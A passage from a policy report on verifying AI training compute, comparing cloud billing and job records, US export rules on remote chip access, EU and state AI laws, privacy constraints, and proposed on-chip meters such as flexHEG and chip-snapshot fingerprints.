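- Only a few providers, fewer than ten, can host frontier training.
- Providers can measure each workload's size, speed and network traffic.
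- Providers verify who their customers are.
- Providers report large workloads to one another or to a central body.
- The developer wants its model within about 18 months.

The provider first applies a deliberately cautious filter, which marks a workload as possible training if its total compute, its speed or the bandwidth between its machines exceeds a limit. The limit for total compute could be 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the American threshold, so that the filter also catches the pieces of a larger run. Disguising a workload does little to help a developer evade the filter, because the developer can add fake activity but can't remove the computation and communication that training requires.

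The system then adds up each customer's marked workloads, combining those that ran one after another and those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. The customer faces an inspection if the total crosses the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to reach it within three or four years.

That speed limit is very low, since reaching 10^26 FLOP in three years takes about 1.06 × 10^18 FLOP/s, the peak rate of roughly 1,070 H100s. The developer with 2,048 H100s in the earlier example would face an inspection, although its month of work came to only about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Many companies that will never train a frontier model can afford 1,070 H100s, which cost about $1.5 million a month at $2 per chip-hour. This weakens Seferis and Fist's argument that false alarms are acceptable because few companies can afford frontier training.

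Identity checks are another weak point. The method adds up workloads by customer, so six front companies could each rent one stage of the run. If the stages ran in parallel, the data they exchanged would still reveal the connection, but stages run in sequence need only one transfer of the model at each handover, which is far less traffic.

### Training across distant sites

Seferis and Fist say their method would fail for parallel training that needs almost no communication. They consider such training unlikely at frontier scale, partly because the experiments they cite used only four groups of eight GPUs.

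Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) are more worried in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. They distinguish distributed training, in which one company coordinates several distant sites, from decentralized training, in which many contributors supply chips and nobody is in charge. Companies have already used distributed training for frontier models such as GPT-4.5. Startups have used chips on different continents to train models with about 10 billion parameters, though these performed worse than conventionally trained models of similar size.

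Both approaches benefit from methods that let separate copies of a model train longer between synchronizations, often cutting communication by a factor of 500. INTELLECT-1, a model trained across continents, synchronized only once every 38 minutes. Kryś and colleagues add that developers could delay some transfers to hide the regular pattern that Seferis and Fist hope to find.

The volume of data is harder to hide than its timing, at least for large models. If each parameter takes one byte, a copy of a 10-billion-parameter model sends 10 gigabytes every 38 minutes, or about 35 megabits per second on average. Many ordinary services send that much. A model with 405 billion parameters would average about 1.4 gigabits per second for months. A provider that charges for outgoing data would have a record of that traffic, though it wouldn't know whether the data were model updates or something else,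 such as video. On present evidence, Seferis and Fist's argument is stronger for frontier models, and Kryś and colleagues' is stronger for smaller ones.

Fully decentralized training would be a bigger problem for records, since there may be no operator to ask. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak, although that work needs far less communication between machines than AI training does. Kryś and colleagues still expect the largest cloud companies to train the most advanced models. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends countermeasures that don't depend on a provider's usage records, including chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing.

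### Sharing information as banks do

Kryś and colleagues think providers could look for parallel structuring by monitoring how much data a group of machines exchanges and with which internet addresses, but expect this to be difficult unless providers share what they find. Banks have the same difficulty with customers who split deposits. U.S. banks report large cash transactions to a central office, and the law protects them from liability when they tell one another about suspected money laundering.

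*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government adapt banks' identity checks to compute. As Ansari describes the plan, each provider would count a customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

In the example with six providers, each performed 20% of the threshold amount, so a warning set at 25% would never go off. A warning set at 10% would go off at all six, and once they compared customer names, they would find a total of 120%. If the developer used 24 providers, each would perform only 5%, and the warning would have to be set at 5% or lower. Lower levels flag many more innocent customers, so the scheme works best when few providers can host the work.

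Customers may reasonably object to direct sharing between providers. Google rents chips to Anthropic and competes with it, so details of Anthropic's purchases elsewhere would be commercially valuable to Google. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' names with codes. Reporting to a central body would protect customers better, because providers would learn nothing about one another's business. But all providers would have to use the same code for the same customer, which requires identity checks good enough to recognize a front company.

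Both versions cover only the providers that take part. A developer could move one stage of its run to its own cluster or to a provider in a country outside the scheme, and the shared total would then leave out that stage's compute. Heim and colleagues consider it essential that several countries adopt the scheme, because AI companies could otherwise move their work to places with weaker oversight.

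## Which laws let regulators obtain these records?

No law gives regulators general access to compute providers' bills and job records. A US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 comes closest, because companies now need to know how much computing power a data center supplies to certain customers. Most other laws depend on what AI developers report about themselves.

### The US rule on remote access to chips

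The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but for years it did not restrict rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, advised in 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was outside its rules, and it repeated this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia. The bureau presents its new rule as a way to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments, in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

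The rule, 15 C.F.R. § 744.24, still applies to the movement of chips, not to their rental. A company needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, puts the threshold for a significant volume at 12,000,000 "aggregate total processing performance".

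The duty can also arise after the chips have arrived. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the official notice of the rule, if a data center later starts supplying that much power to such companies, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get a license. Data centers already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The rule is interim, and the bureau is taking comments until 19 January, so the details may change.

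### How many chips is that?

Total processing performance (TPP) is a measure of a chip's peak speed that the bureau introduced in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = peak rate in trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, this is 989 × 16 = 15,824. With 8-bit numbers, the chip is twice as fast but each number is half as long, so the result is the same. The unit therefore avoids the number-format problem in estimates of training compute.

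The table applies the formula to Nvidia's published peak rates.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 | Eight-GPU servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 759 | 95 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

The threshold is low compared with those in AI safety laws. At 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, 759 H100s would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, just short of the European threshold of 10^25. They would need more than ten years to reach the American threshold of 10^26.

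### Why allocation records are enough for a capacity test

The threshold limits what a data center supplies, so a regulator doesn't need to know how heavily the customer used the chips. It can multiply the number of chips the customer held by the TPP of each. The 2,048 H100s in the earlier example have a combined TPP of 32.4 million, nearly three times the threshold. The total would be the same if the customer's job had crashed on the third day, because the customer still had the chips.

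A billing export or allocation log contains most of the information needed for this test: the account, the type of machine, and the start and end times. The times matter because capacity is a rate. Suppose a customer rents 500 H100s for the first half of a month, then replaces them with 500 others for the second half. Its capacity never exceeds 7.9 million, but an analyst who counted every machine on the monthly bill would get 15.8 million and wrongly conclude that the data center had crossed the threshold.

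Bills are less helpful when customers buy tokens instead of machines. The notice covers "direct or indirect" access to computing power, but hundreds of an AI service's customers may share the same chips, and no allocation record lists a fixed number of chips for each customer.

The notice is also unclear about whether to add customers together. It refers to computing power supplied to "an entity" in a listed country in one place and to "companies" in another. If two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 400 H100s from the same data center, each has 6.3 million TPP, but together they have 12.7 million. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up capacity as key issues for companies to raise in their comments.

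### Linked sites, hidden owners and an exception

The threshold applies to a single data center or to a group of "linked data centers". According to Morrison Foerster, these are sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A provider with 400 H100s in Singapore and 400 more in Malaysia for the same Chinese customer could therefore be over the threshold. The cloud bill would show both regions, but the regulator would need network diagrams or traffic records to tell whether the sites were linked.

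The rule doesn't seem to add up capacity across unconnected data centers. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten separate operators and have 7,000 in total, while each operator supplied only 11.1 million TPP. The developer would have trouble combining the chips in one training run, but it could use them for inference or many smaller experiments.

Identifying a customer may be harder than counting its chips. A billing account in a Singaporean company's name doesn't show whether the company's parent is in Shanghai, so the bureau requires data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including checks for indirect ownership and control.

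The exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that selects posts on social media, is the hardest part of the rule to check from allocation records. The bureau doesn't think these systems pose a comparable threat to national security. But a company such as ByteDance both runs recommender systems and trains language models, and its bill doesn't show which of the two it used the chips for. A data center relying on the exception would need the customer's declaration, and preferably telemetry to check it against.

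### What counts as knowledge, and who must keep records?

"Knowledge" in the export regulations includes being aware that something is highly probable, and the government can infer it from a company's willful avoidance of the facts. Avellar and Grunewald note that, under the bureau's guidance, warning signs in a transaction create a duty to inquire, and companies may not "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the chips.

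This standard makes a provider's own records important evidence. If its billing system showed 1,200 H100s allocated to a company with a well-known Chinese parent, the provider would have trouble arguing that it didn't know. A chip seller on another continent can't see that billing system and could more plausibly claim not to have known, unless it had overlooked obvious warning signs.

Part 762 of the export regulations already requires companies to keep certain records of their transactions, generally for five years, and to produce them when the bureau asks. The November notice lists Part 762 among the parts it amends, but its summary describes licenses and customer checks, not a duty to log which customer held which chips. A careful data-center operator will keep allocation logs anyway, because it would have little other evidence that a customer stayed below 759 H100s.

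The rule should also improve the bureau's information about where chips are. It requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt, but the exporter has to report the shipments. These reports could help a regulator count the chips in several countries where Chinese firms rent them, but not measure how many hours the chips are used.

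### Duties under other export programs

In January 2026, the bureau made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it considers applications case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions. One condition is that the exporter must list any cloud customer the buyer intends to serve if that customer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia, Iran or one of five other places.

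The exporter must also describe how the buyer checks its customers' identities. If the buyer is a cloud company, the exporter must verify that no military or otherwise prohibited user will get remote access. It must verify too that the buyer won't pass models trained on the chips to an undisclosed user without the bureau's permission. The bureau promises to check these statements routinely by "any methods it deems appropriate".

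The list includes names but no chip-hours, and it describes intentions at the time of the application, so a customer who signed up six months later wouldn't be on it. The bureau evidently didn't expect much detail, since it estimated that 100 additional applications a year would take 28.3 hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes each.

Another program produces better data on hardware. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) lets the bureau approve trusted foreign data centers, which can then receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. According to Avellar and Grunewald, these data centers must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. A regulator could use the inventory to get the total for a chip-hour balance. However, the program covers only data centers that choose to apply, and a company that wants to hide its activity has little reason to apply.

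For everyone else, the bureau can ask for export documents. Avellar and Grunewald describe an audit that follows a random sample of chips through licenses, purchase orders, invoices and shipping papers to the final building. The bureau already has the authority to review such papers, though it is unclear how systematically it does so. But once a foreign company has resold the chips, following them may require access to records abroad, and usually another government's cooperation.

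### Two American proposals from 2024

The US government came close to collecting much more. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. The companies would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers whose transactions could result in training a large AI model with dangerous cyber capabilities.

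In September 2024, the department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports from American companies that planned to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, or that had or planned to acquire a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with a fast internal network. The cluster threshold equals about 100,000 H100s computing with 16-bit numbers and is more than 130 times the capacity in the new export rule. The department could then have sent the reporting companies further questions.

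The first proposal would have helped the government connect accounts to real customers, and the second would have covered clusters that developers own and run themselves. Neither would have routinely given officials copies of usage exports or scheduler databases.

The department had finished neither rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. That order had called for the proposal on cluster reports. The proposal on cloud customers also rested on an earlier order, which Trump had signed on the last full day of his first term, so the revocation left part of its legal basis in place. It nevertheless appears to have remained a proposal. The November 2026 rule partly revives the idea of customer checks, but only where advanced chips and customers from listed countries are involved.

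### The compute-provisioning audit

Avellar and Grunewald set out the most detailed plan for obtaining providers' records under export law. In their audit, described earlier, a provider calculates each customer's compute, checks the result against the chip-hours it billed and reports twice a year. They published the plan before the November rule and designed it to enforce a possible cap on the compute that foreign cloud companies supply to certain customers.

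The provider would first link its allocation logs and billing records to a unique identifier for each customer. If it couldn't measure utilization, it would use a standard assumption or estimate it from power consumption. Its reports would include billing and utilization records to support the figures.

To limit the burden, the bureau could require audits only for customers above a certain number of GPU-hours per quarter, in countries where the risk of misuse is high. Avellar and Grunewald also want cloud companies to share information to catch compute structuring.

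They rate the audit "novel" because nobody uses it to enforce export controls or in other verification systems. They also rate it "relatively invasive" because it needs some access to a company's systems or data. These ratings, like the medium rating for effectiveness, are the two authors' judgments and do not come from trials.

The audit measures the computation a customer performs, while the November rule measures the computing capacity it rents. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for six months and runs them at 40% utilization performs about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the proposed audit, the provider would report that figure at the end of the period. Under the November rule, the provider would have crossed the threshold on the first day, even if the chips sat idle throughout. Avellar and Grunewald make the same distinction, observing that total FLOP matters for training thresholds while the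 rate of computation matters for caps on what a provider may supply.

Their audit would therefore be simpler under the rule the government adopted. The provider could skip the conversion to FLOP, the source of most of the uncertainty, and report the largest number of chips each customer held at one time. The bureau might want these reports more often than twice a year, though, because a data center could exceed the threshold in January and the bureau wouldn't learn of it until July.

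Staffing is a practical obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald expect the bureau to remain short of resources even if it gets the $450 million the administration requested for 2027. They would leave much of the work to accredited private auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet. The bureau can introduce audits without a new law by attaching conditions to the licenses it grants. For example, it could require a foreign data center that now needs a license to accept an audit to get one.

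### What AI laws let regulators demand from developers

The European Commission has the broadest power to obtain these records. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation that includes the training time and the computational resources used, such as the number of FLOP. Article 91 lets the Commission request this documentation and any other information it needs to assess whether the developer is complying. It can fine a developer for refusing or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. When it evaluates a model under Article 92, it can also request access to the source code.

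An Article 91 request for "any other information" could cover a billing export or a Slurm database, if the Commission explained why it needed them. But the request goes to the developer, which the Act calls a "provider" (not to be confused with a compute provider). If the developer trains on its own cluster, the Commission can ask for everything the company has. If the developer rents its chips, a cloud company holds the more reliable copy of the bill, and Article 91 does not cover that company. The Commission would then have to accept the developer's copy or persuade the cloud company to help.

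The Act requires developers to document their compute, but the required documentation doesn't include the underlying job logs or GPU readings, so a developer may have deleted them before a regulator requests them.

California and New York give their officials less access to these records. Neither state's law requires developers to submit bills, job records or a routine count of their compute. The state attorneys general enforce the laws and can generally subpoena business records, including a cloud company's, when they investigate a suspected violation. But they would first need a reason to suspect one, and they might not have one if a developer didn't disclose a large training run.

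Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The governor signed the law in July 2026, and it is the first in any state to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, published that month. An auditor who wants to confirm that a developer has applied its safety measures to every frontier model needs a list of those models, and job records would be a good way to check whether the list is complete. Whether auditors ask for job records will depend on how they interpret their task.

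The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 may bring auditors in sooner. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Five of the six are, or own, the American developers with the most compute, and three of those five train largely on their own chips. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If those standards included a count of chips and an account of their use, auditors would see records of private clusters that no cloud bill covers, though the accord gives regulators no legal right to those records.

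| Measure | Who must respond | What the measure provides | Does it reach compute records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | Chip exporters; owners and operators of data centers | License applications and customer checks | Indirectly, as proof of capacity |
| US chip-export rule, January 2026 | Exporters to China and Macau | A list of intended remote users | No |
| Validated data centers | Foreign data centers that join | Inventory logs and half-yearly reports | Chip counts |
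| EU AI Act | Developers | A compute estimate, and more on request | Yes, but through the developer |
| California and New York laws | Developers | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Only through an investigation |
| Illinois law | Large developers | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Depends on the audit |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Outside auditors | Depends on standards due in January 2027 |

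### Privacy and constitutional objections

American courts have mostly rejected the argument that the government needs a warrant to obtain a company's ordinary business records about its customers. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, did not protect a customer's interest in records held by a bank, because they were the bank's own business records. A cloud bill is similar in that it is the cloud provider's own business record.

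The Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). It held that the police needed a warrant to obtain months of records showing where a man's phone had been, even though the records belonged to the phone company. Such records reveal a great deal about a person's private life, and a company's rental of 2,000 GPUs does not. Still, the decision means a regulator can't assume that every record held by a third party is available without a warrant.

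Compute providers have rights of their own. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a city law that required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing a penalty for refusing. The Court did not object to making hotels keep the registers. By analogy, a law could probably require cloud companies to keep allocation logs, as long as the companies could challenge demands for the logs.

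The Stored Communications Act of 1986 may be a bigger obstacle in practice. It generally bars companies that offer computing services to the public from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, with exceptions such as the customer's consent. If providers had to report large workloads to a central body, as some propose, and that body were a government office, they would need consent, legal process or a new law. The Act is less restrictive about sharing such records with private organizations, so an industry-run body might be easier to set up.

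The government can use a subpoena to obtain a customer's name and address, the times and length of service, the type of service and the means of payment. It needs a court order for most other records about a customer, and usually a warrant for content the customer stores. Under these rules, billing data would probably be the easiest evidence of compute use to obtain, detailed telemetry harder, and code and training data the hardest.

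Companies also worry about trade secrets. A rival that saw a year of a developer's chip-hours could learn when the developer began its next big run and roughly how large it was. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep them confidential and then discloses them. Regulators who collect usage records would therefore need strict rules about who can see them.

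The best reply to these objections is that a regulator can test the November threshold using only the customer's identity and ownership, the type and number of chips, and the times when the customer held them. It doesn't need to see any code, training data or model. Few private individuals would be affected, because renting 759 H100s costs about $1.1 million a month at $2 per chip-hour.

Other records reveal more than a bill does. Slurm databases contain employees' names and sometimes their scripts, and network traffic can reveal how a developer divides its model among chips. A regulator will need some of this information to check whether a customer is running a recommender system as claimed, or whether work described as inference is actually training. It would be reasonable to require a stronger justification for obtaining these records than for obtaining a bill.

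## How do existing records compare with meters on the chip?

The most detailed records of AI compute, such as job logs and GPU readings, pass through software that the operator controls. On-chip meters are meant to avoid that weakness, but no AI chip on sale has one, so existing records, whose faults are known, can only be compared with designs that nobody has built.

### How a meter would work

A meter could count the operations a chip performs or, more simply, the time it spends active, then sign each total and send it to a verifier, such as a regulator or treaty inspector. The verifier would still have to guess the chip's utilization if the meter counted only active time.

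*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) made an early and influential proposal to record fingerprints of a model instead of counting anything. A chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, would pause the chip at random moments, copy the part of the model in the chip's memory, and calculate a fingerprint that reveals nothing about the model. The chip would either store the fingerprint or sign it and send it to a server the verifier trusts. If it sent the fingerprint, it couldn't resume work until the server confirmed receipt.

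The developer would later have to explain each fingerprint by submitting a record of the training run, including its data and settings. The verifier would check that this training produces the copied piece of the model. A developer that hid a training run would have fingerprints it couldn't explain.

Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of chips. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s, and a secret run that has already passed the legal limit continues on 4,030 of them for another year. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part and holds a fingerprint from the past 30 days is:

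0.0403 × (1 − e^−3) ≈ 0.038

Sixty inspections spread over the year would then have about a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip:

1 − (1 − 0.038)^60 ≈ 0.90

Finding smaller runs takes far more inspections. Shavit estimated that finding a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take about 232,000 inspections a year, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That would require about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

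*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, broadened the idea by proposing a hardened security module on every data-center AI chip to ensure that it ran valid, current firmware. The chip could then issue signed statements about, for instance, the amount of computation in a training run. The module could also stop a chip that lacked a current license, which goes well beyond metering.

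*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the most developed design, the "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or flexHEG. A second processor would sit between the AI chip and everything else, with access to all the data and instructions going in and out. A sealed enclosure would hold both, and any attempt to open it would erase the signing key. The processors on many chips could combine their measurements, so that a developer could show that a model took less than a given number of FLOP without revealing the exact figure.

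Combining measurements from several chips can count the same work twice. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a scheme in which each processor attaches a "receipt" to its results, stating how much computation went into them. Suppose chip A does 10 units of work and sends the result to chips B and C, which each do 5 more and pass their results to D. The receipts from B and C each show 15 units, so D would calculate a total of 30 when the chips had done only 20. The receipts therefore have to identify where the work took place. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the flexHEG study, estimates that a log covering a million separate sources would take up only about 30 megabytes.

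### What today's chips contain

The H100's performance counters measure operations, memory use, network traffic and power, according to Ansari, but the operator controls them. The chip also has no sealed log of its use, as Monfared, Ganji and colleagues note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026).

The security features are more promising. Nvidia fuses a secret key into each H100 during manufacture, and the chip checks that its firmware carries a valid signature. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed description of its identity and configuration but not of its work. These features support confidential computing, which lets a cloud customer run a program without exposing its data to the machine's owner. But Monfared and colleagues report that researchers have broken Nvidia's confidential computing at low cost, and Nvidia says it is not meant to withstand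 advanced physical attacks.

A firmware update might turn some of these parts into a basic meter. Nvidia once did something somewhat similar, using firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs. The owner would have to be prevented from reinstalling the old firmware, and older chips may lack the necessary hardware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes firmware as the fastest way to build a related device, a switch that stops unauthorized use, but warns that a skilled attacker could target a single weak point. It proposes putting thousands of small security circuits in future chips instead. By Ansari's figures, 10,000 of these circuits would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the number in an H100.

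### Bills and logs against meters

The entries for meters in this table describe what the designs would do if they worked.

| | Existing records | On-chip meters |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Hourly bills include all rented time; job logs can omit work | All work on a metered chip, but nothing on other chips |
| Falsifiability | Tenants can alter little; operators can alter most of what they keep | Hard to alter with ordinary software; open to physical attack and design flaws |
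| Coverage | Chips of any age, but no independent record for most private clusters | No chips today; eventually new chips, including those in private clusters |
| Cost | Mostly staff time | New chip designs, a register of owners and inspections |
| Time to deploy | Now, or about a year for formal audits | Roughly five and a half to eight years |
| Confidentiality | Bills reveal scale and timing; job logs reveal more | Could reveal only whether a total is below a limit |

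The best argument for meters is completeness, since they would count even the work that staff started without going through Slurm. But each meter covers only its own chip, so perfect readings from 95,000 chips would not show that the operator owns another 5,000. CNAS accepts that on-chip mechanisms would need a way to track who owns each chip, and inspections where necessary. A register of chip owners would also let the regulator require a reading from every chip, even if the reading was zero.

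Meters would be harder to falsify than existing records, because an operator would have to defeat hardware instead of editing a database. Physical attacks also have to be repeated on each chip. If an operator tampered with 38,000 H100s in a cluster of 100,000, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three months, inspecting ten chips at random would have a 99% chance of including at least one that had been tampered with. Inspectors would recognize the tampering only if it left visible marks, which is why Ansari argues for meters that preserve evidence of an attack rather than ones that can withstand any attack.

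Design flaws are more worrying because one method could work on every chip of the same model. Baker and colleagues expect the security features in current and next-generation AI chips not to be robust enough for verification. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component with a high security certification. Intel also reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind in 2024. Someone could even add a weakness in the factory, and Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* that no single technique gives enough protection against that.

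Existing records have their clearest advantage over on-chip meters in coverage, at least for the next several years. If the world's stock of AI chips keeps doubling about every nine months, chips sold after a metering rule took effect would make up three quarters of all compute within 18 months, but the older, unmetered chips would still exist. The 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could form more than 500 clusters of 38,000, each able to train a model at the American threshold.

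Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing just 4 million old H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Adding the extra circuits to new chips should be cheap, but nobody knows how much a flexHEG would slow a chip down by checking everything that passes in and out. Existing records cost far less because companies already pay to keep them, so a regulator mainly has to pay for people who can read them.

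The timetable comes from CNAS's estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden the technology. Ansari adds another four years for enough of the new chips to enter use. If firms started now, enough of the new chips would be in use between mid-2032 and late 2034. Avellar and Grunewald chose their audits of billing and allocation records partly because the US government could set them up in about a year.

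Meters are in principle better for confidentiality, since a flexHEG wouldn't have to expose the timing of a developer's runs the way bills do. But developers would have to trust a device with access to everything their chips send and receive. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source so that all sides can examine it, and acknowledge that early versions may have to compromise on security.

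### Ansari's ratings and the case for each approach

Ansari's taxonomy of April 2026 sorts 20 hardware-level mechanisms into four levels of readiness. Cloud billing records and related data are at the top level, "currently deployable", which means that working prototypes or production systems exist, because providers already collect these data for their own business. On-chip metering is two levels lower, at "requires R&D", which means that it is plausible but has no working prototype. The level between them, "near-term", covers mechanisms that need engineering but no basic research, and the lowest level, "speculative", covers those that are only concepts.

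These ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, not results from tests or an expert survey. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Chip companies could secretly be further along than the published work shows, but the gap between the ratings is probably right, because existing records rely on systems that already send monthly invoices, while on-chip meters rely on hardware with no public prototype.

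Ansari considers billing data well suited to domestic regulation but of little use for verifying a treaty, because a government that wanted to cheat could order its cloud companies to falsify their bills. Ansari rates on-chip metering highest for treaties. For domestic use, where providers cooperate, Ansari suggests adapting the counters in existing chips, and for international agreements, developing sealed designs.

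For a domestic regulator, the main advantage of existing records is that they are available sooner than meter readings. Amazon and Google could produce Anthropic's usage exports for last year if a law required it, and they have no obvious reason to have understated the hours they billed. A regulator that waited for meters would have no independent figures for any model trained before the early 2030s.

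Meters are most valuable in private clusters such as Google's, where they would provide the first independent measurement of the work. Even a meter that experts could break would help, because breaking thousands of them takes time, money and accomplices, while one database administrator can delete a job record.

### What a meter would leave open

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its data center for inference and 20% for training, when the whole site is training one model. A plain operation counter wouldn't reveal the false claim, because the total could be the same in both cases. To detect it, the regulator would need the developer's chips to record which results fed into which others, or would need evidence about the network.

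Records that AI companies already keep could help with the inference part. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google log the number of tokens in each request to their models. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to process one. If the logs show 50 trillion tokens in a year, inference explains about 10^25 FLOP:

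2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^13 = 10^25 FLOP

If meters on the same chips recorded 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the other 2 × 10^25 would need another explanation. The developer could inflate the token count, but paying customers have their own bills, which could be checked against it. Nobody outside the company has a matching record for free services.

A meter also can't show which operations count under the law. Perfect meters would replace the assumed utilization with a measurement, but the regulator would still need job records, and probably an explanation from the engineers, to find out which hours went to an abandoned model and which to experiments.

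Receipts that follow data from chip to chip would help trace a model's history. But if a developer generates training text on one cluster, stores it and later loads it into another, the second cluster would treat it as outside data. *Technical Options* calls this "FLOP laundering" and suggests adding a fingerprint of all outside data to the log. The verifier could then ask where the data came from, though the chip that produced it might not have a meter.

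The largest gap is chips outside the register, such as smuggled ones, because meters on other chips would not record what they did. Legal exemptions could create similar gaps. Shavit noted that the same chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and that there is no straightforward way to detect training in firmware. Until someone solves that problem, some chips would have to be exempt from snapshots, and a developer could use those for a secret run.

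### Measures that need no new chips

Some of the protection expected from on-chip meters is available before the meters are. The easiest step is to deposit evidence outside the operator's control as soon as it exists, as with the nightly fingerprints of job records described earlier. In a stricter version, based on Shavit's rule that a chip must wait for a receipt, the scheduler could register each large job with an outside server and start it only after the server replied. Staff could still bypass the scheduler and start programs by hand, so the regulator would also need a chip-hour balance for the site.

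Such deposits would take little space. If 2,048 chips each saved one of Shavit's snapshots every ten days, they would produce about 6,100 fingerprints in a month. At 32 bytes each, a common fingerprint length, they would total about 200 kilobytes.

Attestation can make the balance more reliable. If every chip at a site had to sign a fresh challenge each day, the regulator would have a good count of the chips that were present and switched on, without relying on the owner's inventory. The count wouldn't show what the chips did, but it would establish how many installed chip-hours the operator has to explain. If a chip stopped responding, the regulator would have reason to ask why.

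Nvidia has started to require something close to this from some customers. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialize in AI chips) outside the United States will have to use Nvidia's fleet software, which was previously optional. The software will verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department.

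The Chip Security Act, which a House committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would extend location checks to more chips by requiring them for exported AI chips. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia staff had privately told him they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). In November, senators were considering adding the bill to the annual defense act.

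Servers at known places can check a chip's location by timing its signed replies, since a signal can't travel faster than light. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A company of Nvidia's size could easily afford this, and the results would help build the register that usage meters need.

Timing can also give a rough idea of whether a chip is busy. Monfared and colleagues propose sending a GPU randomly generated matrix multiplications at unpredictable moments and timing how long it takes to finish them. A busy chip should take longer than the known time for an idle one. They describe the results as useful hints rather than proof. An operator could pause a hidden job to run a test, although frequent tests would then slow the job down.

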